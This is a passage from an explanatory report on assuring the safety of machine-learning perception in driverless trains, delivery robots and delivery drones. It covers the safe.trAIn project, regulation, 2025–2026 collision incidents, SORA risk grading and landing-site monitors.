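Approval is weakest for the learned component, which has no detailed standard. EN 50716, the railway software standard, mentions machine learning but doesn't explain how to approve it. The maker of a trained obstacle detector therefore has to propose its own rules and convince the assessor that they are good enough. Thomas and Conrad expect the railway to adapt methods from cars and aviation in the coming years.

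### A driverless regional train in simulation

Germany's safe.trAIn project tried to work out what such a maker could submit for obstacle detection on a regional train at GoA 3 or 4. The German economics ministry and the EU funded the project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025. VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) lists consortium members including Siemens, technology companies, research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV organisations, which test and assess technical products.

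The design uses cameras, lidar and satellite positioning. It has three object detectors. One works without machine learning, another uses a trained network, and a third looks specifically for pedestrians and large objects. A track detector marks which pixels in the camera image belong to the track, and a localisation function places the train on a digital map. The system combines these results to decide whether an object is an obstacle. Runtime monitors check the components.

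The 1% target makes this kind of redundancy attractive. Two detectors that each miss 10% of people would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. But if a tenth of each detector's misses had a shared cause, the pair would miss 1.8% and fail to meet the target.

The safety argument has five parts, which the project calls pillars: suitable development processes, redundancy in the design, an understanding of why the system gives its answers, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. Strength in one is supposed to make up for weakness in another, but the project had no agreed way to measure how much, so this remained a matter of judgement.

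Under the third pillar, engineers checked whether a network's "obstacle" class had learned the concepts of a vehicle on the rails and a human on the rails. Both concepts were present in one layer of the network, but with identical scores. Zeller thinks this suggests that the class responds to a context common to both. If so, the network might classify something as an obstacle partly because of its surroundings, and perform worse when a person stands in an unusual place. Zeller also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting such scores.

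For the fourth pillar, the partners built an automated simulation environment called a virtual test field. It loads the latest version of the software, starts a scenario, records the components' output and runs the tests. The engineers could store cases the network had predicted badly and use them in later development. They also worked with public railway images and with recordings from a railway company's test site.

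In their final report for *safe.trAIn*, two Fraunhofer institutes (Weiß, Drabek and colleagues) describe several tools for finding weaknesses that an average score hides. One tool uses a general-purpose image model to label each pedestrian by features such as age and clothing, then searches for groups that the detector handles much worse than the rest. A search like this could have exposed the missed construction worker in SMIRK. The tool found five weak groups in a set of railway images, but its labels were unreliable for subtle features such as posture and accessories, so a person has to check them.

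A visual analysis of a person detector revealed weaknesses in inner-city surroundings. Weiß and colleagues suggest that such areas could be excluded from the operational design domain (ODD). This would severely restrict a regional train, because most of its journeys start or end in a town.

For the fifth pillar, Fraunhofer developed an out-of-distribution monitor called PROWL. Engineers give it five to ten example pictures of each kind of object that the ODD lists. A large pretrained network turns the examples of each kind into a typical pattern of numbers. PROWL compares every pixel of a new picture with these patterns and marks the pixel as unknown if none is similar enough. On recordings from the test site, it marked a shopping trolley and a car on the track as unknown.

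PROWL also marked a human dummy as unknown, because it did not resemble the real people in the examples. Weiß and colleagues conclude that further development needs realistic data. PROWL flagged a small signal between two tracks as well, which was correct by its own rule because the ODD did not list such signals. However, a train that braked for every unlisted piece of railway equipment would make little progress. The results on railway pictures were mostly qualitative, because no public collection of real unexpected objects on railway lines was available.

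### One concern, from requirement to evidence

The project developed a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns to decide what the safety case had to contain. A concern is an AI-specific problem that may make a system less safe, such as wrong labels or a lack of robustness. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps. First, a team of AI, safety and railway experts lists the concerns that apply. The team then divides each concern into concrete goals, and turns each goal into a requirement that can be checked against evidence. Finally, it applies measurements and countermeasures at the right stage of development until the component meets every requirement.

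Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate it on the track detector. One of their concerns is that a network that does well on synthetic data may do badly in the real world. Developers use simulated pictures of imminent railway accidents because real ones are scarce.

The first goal is that the detector performs about equally well on both kinds of picture. The measure is intersection over union, which divides the area that the network and the correct label both mark as track by the area that at least one of them marks. If the network marks 900 pixels, the label covers 1,000 and they share 800, the score is 800 / 1,100, or 0.73. The requirement compares the averages:

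|average score on real pictures − average score on synthetic pictures| ≤ ε₁

Equal scores can be a coincidence that depends on which pictures the team chose. The second goal is therefore that the network also processes both kinds in a similar way. Engineers record how strongly its internal units respond to each set of pictures and calculate the distance between the two distributions:

distance(responses to real pictures, responses to synthetic pictures) ≤ ε₂

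The evidence is the two measured values. For a fair comparison, the sets must also be alike in other respects, such as how much fog they contain.

This chain is much easier to inspect than a general assurance that the simulator is realistic. Its weakness is that Schnitzer and colleagues leave the two thresholds to the expert team. Suppose the detector scores 0.92 on real pictures and 0.89 on synthetic ones. It passes if ε₁ is 0.05 and fails if ε₁ is 0.01, and nobody has shown which of these values corresponds to missing 1% of people. The comparison also works only for scenes that have both real and synthetic pictures, but developers need synthetic pictures most for accidents they have never photographed.

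Weiß and colleagues report that the project ended without defined thresholds for the metrics, so the partners could judge only qualitatively how much the metrics contributed to the safety case.

Schnitzer and colleagues set aside deliberate attacks on the track detector because the project's risk analysis considered them extremely unlikely. Haxthausen and colleagues are more worried, pointing out that somebody could shine a lamp at a switched-off signal, and that a railway can warn its drivers about a new attack much faster than it can retrain and recertify a neural network.

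### What the project did not manage to show

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, name methods that can provide evidence that 17 of the 22 concerns on the project's list have been dealt with. These methods include robustness tests for the model, reviews of design decisions and trials on the target hardware. Another concern is that the meaning of what the network has learned could change, but Zeller and Schnitzer consider this irrelevant because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with the other four.

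- **Synthetic data.** Measures of the gap exist, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that adequately shows its absence.
- **Rare and extreme cases.** Engineers would need a way to find these within the ODD, and a reliable detector for situations missing from the training data.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not show that developers had reduced the different kinds of uncertainty sufficiently or that a monitor could handle the rest.
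- **Data drift.** Methods exist to notice that conditions on the line have changed, but nobody had applied them to this train.

Counting 17 successes out of 22 would be misleading, because the four gaps concern the unusual situations in which an obstacle detector must be shown to work. A system could have excellent documentation and accurate labels and still fail to detect a person lying between the rails in snow. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, so even resolving all 22 concerns could leave unlisted weaknesses, which UL 4600 is meant to address through measurements in service.

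According to Fraunhofer IKS, the TÜV partners prepared a conceptual assessment of the plan for demonstrating safety. This assessment was not an approval of a train.

The project also contributed to two public specifications, which German standards bodies published in 2025. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railways. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to describe an ODD for rail and classifies conditions such as weather and infrastructure. Both help a maker and an assessor agree on what a system is for, but not on how reliable it has to be. A third specification, on how to choose metrics for safety-critical AI, would have dealt with the problem that held back the safety case. Fraunhofer and the standards bodies had drafted plans for it, but dropped it because important partners lacked the resources and the project gave priority to other topics.

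Thomas and Conrad's review suggests making the requirements more precise by dividing the ODD into many small domains, an idea from Schleiss and colleagues (2022). One domain might be an adult standing on a straight track in drizzle, 400 to 500 metres away. Each domain gets its own requirement, a check that the training data represent it, and its own tests. An assessor could then trace the general requirement to detect people down to testable requirements, although there is not yet an accepted way to measure coverage inside the neural network.

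With 1,000 small domains and a 1% limit on the failure rate in each, the rule of three requires 300,000 failure-free tests. A simulator could run them, but the safety case would then depend on synthetic data again. Thomas and Conrad expect such measures to give a single learned component only a low integrity level, and they rely on the surrounding design for the rest.

### Freight trains, metros and high-speed trains

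In 2022, Haxthausen and colleagues designed an autonomous train controller on paper and evaluated it against UL 4600. They concluded that freight trains, metros and trams with this design could be certified, but that assuring the safety of high-speed passenger trains was infeasible because obstacle detection worked reliably only up to 120 km/h.

The design keeps conventional functions strictly apart from learned ones, so engineers can certify the conventional part under existing standards. When a function fails, the train can slow down, stop, or continue under remote control. Unlike an aircraft, a train can usually stop safely when its perception system cannot determine what is ahead.

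Later work gives little support to the optimistic half of the prediction. The safe.trAIn partners spent three years on obstacle detection and still could not provide complete evidence. In the shunting simulations in the fifth section, a dangerous situation still occurred in about one run in six with the best combination of safeguards, though the detector was weak. UL 4600 also sets no limit on risk, so a European applicant who followed it would still have to derive one under the common safety method.

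The categories are also too broad, because detection requirements depend more on speed, brakes and access to the track than on what the train carries. A metro on a closed track does not need the detector, and a tram at 25 km/h can stop within 34 metres. A heavy freight train that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1,100 metres to stop from 120 km/h, more than the regional train in the first example.

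The pessimistic conclusion is sound if the system must prevent the collision, because at 300 km/h a person would be three pixels tall at the stopping distance. The conclusion changes if the system only has to match the driver, who can't stop for something five kilometres away either. High-speed lines rely instead on fences, bridges in place of level crossings, and signals displayed in the cab. If matching the driver is enough, a driverless high-speed train on a well-protected line might need less from its cameras than a regional train that passes a level crossing every few kilometres.

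Trials on open lines have mostly started where the stopping distance is short or a person is still on board. Haxthausen and colleagues describe French tests at up to 25 km/h under a driver's supervision. In Lower Saxony, the ARTE project set out to examine whether regional trains could run at GoA 3. In an April 2025 presentation, Zeller still described automation for open surroundings as being in research and development, with no product available.

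In early 2025 the US Federal Railroad Administration approved a pilot programme in Georgia for driverless freight vehicles built by Parallel Systems. The vehicles are battery-powered and carry containers without a locomotive. The approval covers testing in stages on particular lines. Because each vehicle has its own motors and brakes, the company expects it to stop in a much shorter distance than a conventional freight train, so its sensors would not have to detect obstacles as far ahead.

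## What is required of delivery robots and delivery drones?

Lawmakers ask much less of a delivery robot than of a train or car because it can stop quickly and carries little kinetic energy. A robot on a pavement needs about two metres to stop, while a regional train at 120 km/h needs about 800. To take illustrative weights and speeds, a 35 kg robot moving at 6 km/h has about 50 joules of kinetic energy, while a 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h has about 190,000. A direct hit from the robot will rarely kill a healthy adult, and the robot can usually stop safely when its perception is uncertain.

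The comparison counts only the robot's own energy, but the worst injuries can involve energy from other sources. A 70 kg adult who trips and falls releases roughly 600 joules, twelve times the robot's energy, and such a fall can break an elderly person's hip. A blind person may not notice a low robot approaching from the side. On a road, the danger comes from vehicles that hit the robot, brake for it or swerve around it, and a 15-tonne bus at 40 km/h has over 900,000 joules.

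Stopping can itself cause harm. A robot that halts on a narrow pavement blocks a wheelchair user, who may have to go back to the last dropped kerb and continue in the road. A robot that halts on a railway crossing is an obstacle for a train that cannot stop in time.

### State laws, European machinery rules and city permits

More than 20 American states treat delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. These states call them personal delivery devices, and their laws mostly limit weight and speed, but the limits differ widely. Washington State allows less than 120 pounds (54 kg) without cargo and 6 mph, which gives an empty robot at most about 200 joules of kinetic energy. Pennsylvania allows 550 pounds (250 kg) and 12 mph in pedestrian areas, or about 3,600 joules, and 25 mph on roads, or over 15,000 joules.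 A safety argument based on low kinetic energy is much weaker for a robot at Pennsylvania's limits.

Pennsylvania's law also requires drivers to yield to the robots at crosswalks, and the robots to give way to pedestrians and cyclists, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. A robot can give way only to people it detects, but the law sets no minimum detection rate. States rely more on insurance and human oversight. Washington requires at least $100,000 of insurance cover. In Arizona, the operating company must have an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take physical control of it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*.

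Operators of large fleets may have limited ability to monitor their robots actively. Pepe Aaviksoo, head of operations at Starship Technologies, one of the largest makers of delivery robots, said his company cannot watch its robots constantly because it has several thousand of them worldwide (ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*). An office team takes over when necessary.

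The European Union regulates delivery robots as products. Its Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers pavement robots that don't fall under vehicle type approval. Autonomous mobile machinery must either work in a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could put people at risk. Only the second option is realistic on a public pavement, so pavement robots are in effect legally required to detect these obstacles, but the regulation doesn't specify an acceptable rate of missed detections.

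Makers of most machines may assess compliance themselves, but an independent body must be involved if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define that phrase. It could cover only systems that continue learning after sale, which would exclude a pedestrian detector with fixed weights, or it could cover any behaviour that came from training. The narrower reading fits the wording better but the purpose less well, because a fixed network is just as hard to check against a specification as one that keeps learning.

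A maker can avoid having to show that the network is safe by keeping it out of the safety function, for instance by having a conventional distance sensor stop the robot before it touches anyone. This is harder when the robot crosses a road, because a distance sensor cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, and a mistake about the light can injure somebody.

Neither kind of rule determines which pavements are suitable, so cities have added their own. Chicago allows the robots under a pilot programme that ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. Chicago has banned them from two small areas, San Francisco limits where they may go, and Toronto has kept them off its pavements since 2021, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. Santa Monica has a single operator with 50 to 100 robots, and its programme manager told WSOC-TV in *Could delivery robots help pay for better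 city sidewalks?* that complaints are infrequent. A city can use a permit to exclude narrow pavements or difficult junctions from the operational design domain without having to judge the perception network.

### What the robot standards cover

Three sets of standards are relevant, and none appears to limit how many people a learned detector may miss.

- ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry a person. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally. Makers must analyse hazards such as collisions and instability, and give each safety function a performance level. As with ASILs, the failure rates behind these levels leave out a working network's missed detections.
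- UL 3300 is an American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It deals with fire, electric shock and mechanical hazards, among others.
- The ISO 4448 series concerns robots in public areas, including how they share pavements and kerbs with people. The first part, an overview, appeared in 2024, and much of the series is still in development.

A maker that follows these standards therefore still has to choose its own limit for missed pedestrians and its own way of testing whether the robot meets it. The methods for cars could help, but no pavement-robot law described above requires a safety case.

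### Collisions in 2025 and 2026

At about 18:00 on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, in front of a city bus. The driver braked, the bus pushed the robot along, and up to nine passengers were injured, according to Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026). The passengers fell because the bus slowed suddenly, so the robot's own energy contributed almost nothing to their injuries.

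Starship had developed the robot, which the delivery company Bolt was using. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Aaviksoo attributed the error to darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from the robot's point of view, and a light sensor that had not worked properly. He added that the robot may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching it. This does not explain why it did not react to the bus, which should also have made it wait.

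The city's transport company said that the robot left before the police arrived. Aaviksoo replied that the support team had moved it to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes, and had seen no sign of an emergency because the bus had driven on. According to ERR News, Estonian rules require an operator to notify the emergency services if they can recognise that somebody is hurt, for example through a camera. The injured people were inside the bus, where the robot's cameras could hardly show them.

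A robot in Philadelphia made a similar mistake in May 2026. It entered a crosswalk against a stop signal, and a turning truck hit it (FOX 29 Philadelphia's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia*). Its maker, Avride, equips its robots with lidar as well as cameras, but lidar does not show which traffic light is on.

A cyclist in Jersey City says that an Avride delivery robot cut in front of him in October 2025 and that he suffered concussion and a broken collarbone. Avride declined to discuss the details because of the legal dispute, but said that it programmes its robots to obey traffic and safety rules. Its website had claimed that the robots stop immediately for unexpected objects and never collide with people, according to Seoul Shinmun's *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (2026). A robot that stops immediately could still cause a crash if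 it stops in a cyclist's path.

Even a slow delivery robot may seriously injure a pedestrian. In 2026 a woman sued Starship over a collision at Arizona State University in September 2023, when she was 73. She alleges that the robot passed her, suddenly reversed and knocked her down, causing permanent injuries. Starship said that the robot had detected an oncoming vehicle. According to the police report quoted in PhonAndroid's *Si vous vous faites renverser par un robot livreur*, the robot then struck her again, and no vehicle was trying to enter the car park at the time. If so, the second impact may have followed a false alarm. Whether or not a vehicle was coming, the robot failed to allow for a person directly behind it.

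Two delivery robots shattered the glass of bus shelters in Chicago within a week in March 2026, without injuring anyone. Serve Robotics, which operated one of them, said it was reviewing the crash to make improvements. Coco Robotics, which operated the other, began an investigation and agreed to pay for the repair (Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*). Cameras and lidar are known to have difficulty detecting glass because light passes through it, but neither company had given a cause.

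Obstructions leave fewer records than collisions. A Chicago resident who wants the robots suspended told MyJoyOnline that people frequently have to step into the street to avoid them. A councillor in Glendale, California, described broken-down robots in the way and a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person. A robot that stops correctly for a person may still block their way, so a low collision count is weak evidence that pedestrians can get past.

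Coco gave one of the few public exposure figures when it said the Chicago crash was its first with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries (The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*). One event in a million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 210,000 miles. The figure also covers only collisions with structures. Outsiders would need the number of crossings and red-light violations to judge how safely the robots cross roads, and the number of people the robots meet to judge how they treat pedestrians.

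Official records don't fill this gap. Before the Tallinn crash, Estonia's Transport Administration had registered no delivery robot accidents with casualties, but its head of road safety told ERR News that some might have gone unreported. American federal crash reporting, which made the Waymo comparison possible, applies to motor vehicles on roads.

### How SORA grades a drone flight

A delivery drone weighs less than many pavement robots but hits the ground with much more energy if it falls. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) works through the approval of a 7 kg drone, about a metre across, that carries defibrillators over a city at 120 metres. If it fell from that height, it would hit the ground at 48.5 metres a second with 8,230 joules of energy, about 170 times that of the example robot.

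In Europe, such a flight normally belongs to the "specific" category, between low-risk flights that need no prior permission and those that need certification, as crewed aircraft do. The operator applies for permission using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities.

1. The operator finds the ground risk class, which rises with the drone's size and energy and with the number of people below.
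2. The operator finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft.
3. Mitigations can lower both classes. For ground risk, M1 reduces the number of people exposed, M2 reduces the harm of an impact, and M3 is an emergency response plan.
4. A table converts the two remaining classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives for the drone, its crew and its procedures.

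The defibrillator drone starts with a ground risk of 6 and an air risk of c. Guerin and colleagues found that none of the mitigations lowered the ground risk. M1 usually means choosing a route with few people underneath, but a route across a city passes over busy roads and crowds. A response plan (M3) takes effect too late, because a drone that comes down on a busy road is dangerous almost at once. A medium-quality plan only keeps the ground risk from rising by a point.

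Guerin and colleagues gave no credit for a parachute, the usual M2 measure, because a drone that drifts onto a busy road can still make drivers swerve and kill several people. A parachute does greatly reduce the danger to a person underneath. If it slows the drone to 5 metres a second, the impact energy falls to about 90 joules. But as in Tallinn, low impact energy does not protect people from the accidents a machine can cause in traffic.

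The table shows the result under version 2.0 of SORA. The last two rows add hypothetical credit for an emergency landing function that steers the drone to a safe place.

| Mitigation accepted | Final ground risk | SAIL with air risk c |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate response plan | 7 | VI |
| Medium response plan | 6 | V |
| Plan and one point for emergency landing | 5 | IV |
| Plan and two points for emergency landing | 4 | IV |

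The first point matters because EASA requires a type certificate for the drone at SAIL V or VI, which could bring in EASA's learning assurance. At SAIL IV, EASA verifies the design in a lighter procedure. The second point changes nothing, because air risk class c alone requires SAIL IV.

JARUS published version 2.5 of its risk assessment method, SORA, in 2024. This version bases ground risk on the drone's size and speed and the population density instead of impact energy, and no longer counts the emergency response plan as a ground risk mitigation. A one-metre drone flying at up to 25 metres a second over a city with 5,000 to 50,000 people per square kilometre still has a ground risk class of 6 before mitigations.

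### A camera that chooses where to land

Guerin and colleagues used a camera and a neural network to choose emergency landing sites for the defibrillator drone. Because roads and buildings rarely move, an emergency landing function could instead choose a site from a map, with no learned component. But in this drone's design, the main reasons for an emergency landing are loss of communication and loss of position, and a drone that does not know where it is cannot make good use of a map.

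They also proposed criteria for giving such a function M1 credit. It must keep the drone away from roads under the actual conditions of the flight, and the distance must allow for a parachute's drift. For stronger credit, it must also cope with wind, delays and single failures. At the lowest level of evidence, the operator only declares that the function works. At the medium level, the operator must test it on public datasets and on video from the place of operation, which the authority checks, and a runtime monitor must supervise the network. At the highest level, an independent party must validate the claim, and the tests must cover a wide range of light and weather. SORA grades a mitigation by the weaker of its safety benefit and its evidence, so a function supported only by a declaration gets the lowest grade, however well it works.

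Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) built and tested such a function in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*. A network labels each pixel of a reduced-resolution camera image with a class such as road, building, tree or car. Conventional software then finds places with no road, car or building within a safety radius of at least two metres, and ranks them. Before the drone flies to the best one, a monitor runs the same network on that part of the image at full resolution. If the monitor finds something unsafe, the function tries the next site. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

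They used 70 pictures of city scenes from video sequences not used in training, and added artificial faults. The table gives results for the full-resolution monitor. Its last column compares the whole function with opening the parachute immediately, using the researchers' own hazard score. Zero means no improvement, and 1 is the maximum.

| Pictures | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Average safety gain |
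|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.65 |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.43 |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.35 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.64 |

On average, the function was safer than the parachute alone in every condition, and the monitor made it safer still. But the monitor accepted almost a fifth of the unsafe sites it checked in clear pictures and a third in fog. A stricter version, which also rejected sites where the network was uncertain, caught 89.6% of the unsafe sites in clear pictures, but it discarded more safe sites and its average safety gain was slightly smaller. Adding Monte Carlo dropout barely changed the results and raised the checking time from about 2 seconds to over 30.

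Guerin and colleagues concluded that existing monitors are not robust enough to ensure the safety of critical systems. By their criteria, the function has a monitor and has been tested on public data, but it still lacks tests at the place of operation. The average gain is also hard to convert into SORA credit, because one point in version 2.5 corresponds to roughly a tenfold reduction in risk to people on the ground, while the hazard score uses weights that the researchers chose for trees, grass and roads. The camera was angled forward, so the pictures did not show the exact spot below the drone, and the researchers used the bottom centre of each picture instead.

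A test that could support credit would count how often complete landings end on a road, with and without the function. By the rule of three, even 70 landings without an error would put the failure rate below about 4%. That limit would be compatible with a tenfold reduction if landings with the parachute alone ended on a road at least 40% of the time, but it would be too weak to show one if they did so 10% of the time.

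### American rules for flying beyond the pilot's sight

Most delivery flights take the drone beyond its pilot's sight. American operators need individual approvals for this, and the FAA proposed on 7 August 2025 to replace them with a general rule, Part 108. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026. As the deadline approached, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the FAA had still not issued the rule and that the White House had been reviewing it since 10 July. In July, a senior transport official said that the final text would closely match the proposal (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

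Under the proposal, makers would declare that their drones meet standards accepted by the FAA instead of obtaining a type certificate. The right of way is the most disputed part because it determines which aircraft a drone has to detect. A drone would generally have priority over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. The exceptions are busy controlled airspace, aircraft taking off or landing, and the most densely populated areas (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*).

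A drone needs only a radio receiver, not learned perception, to detect an aircraft that broadcasts its position. To avoid one that does not, it needs a camera, radar or another sensor, probably with a trained detector. Over open country, the proposal would make the pilots of non-broadcasting aircraft responsible for keeping clear, which would remove much of the drone's perception problem, although a small drone is very hard to see from a cockpit. Over a dense city, the drone would have to yield to non-broadcasting aircraft as well, and its operator would have to show that it can detect them.
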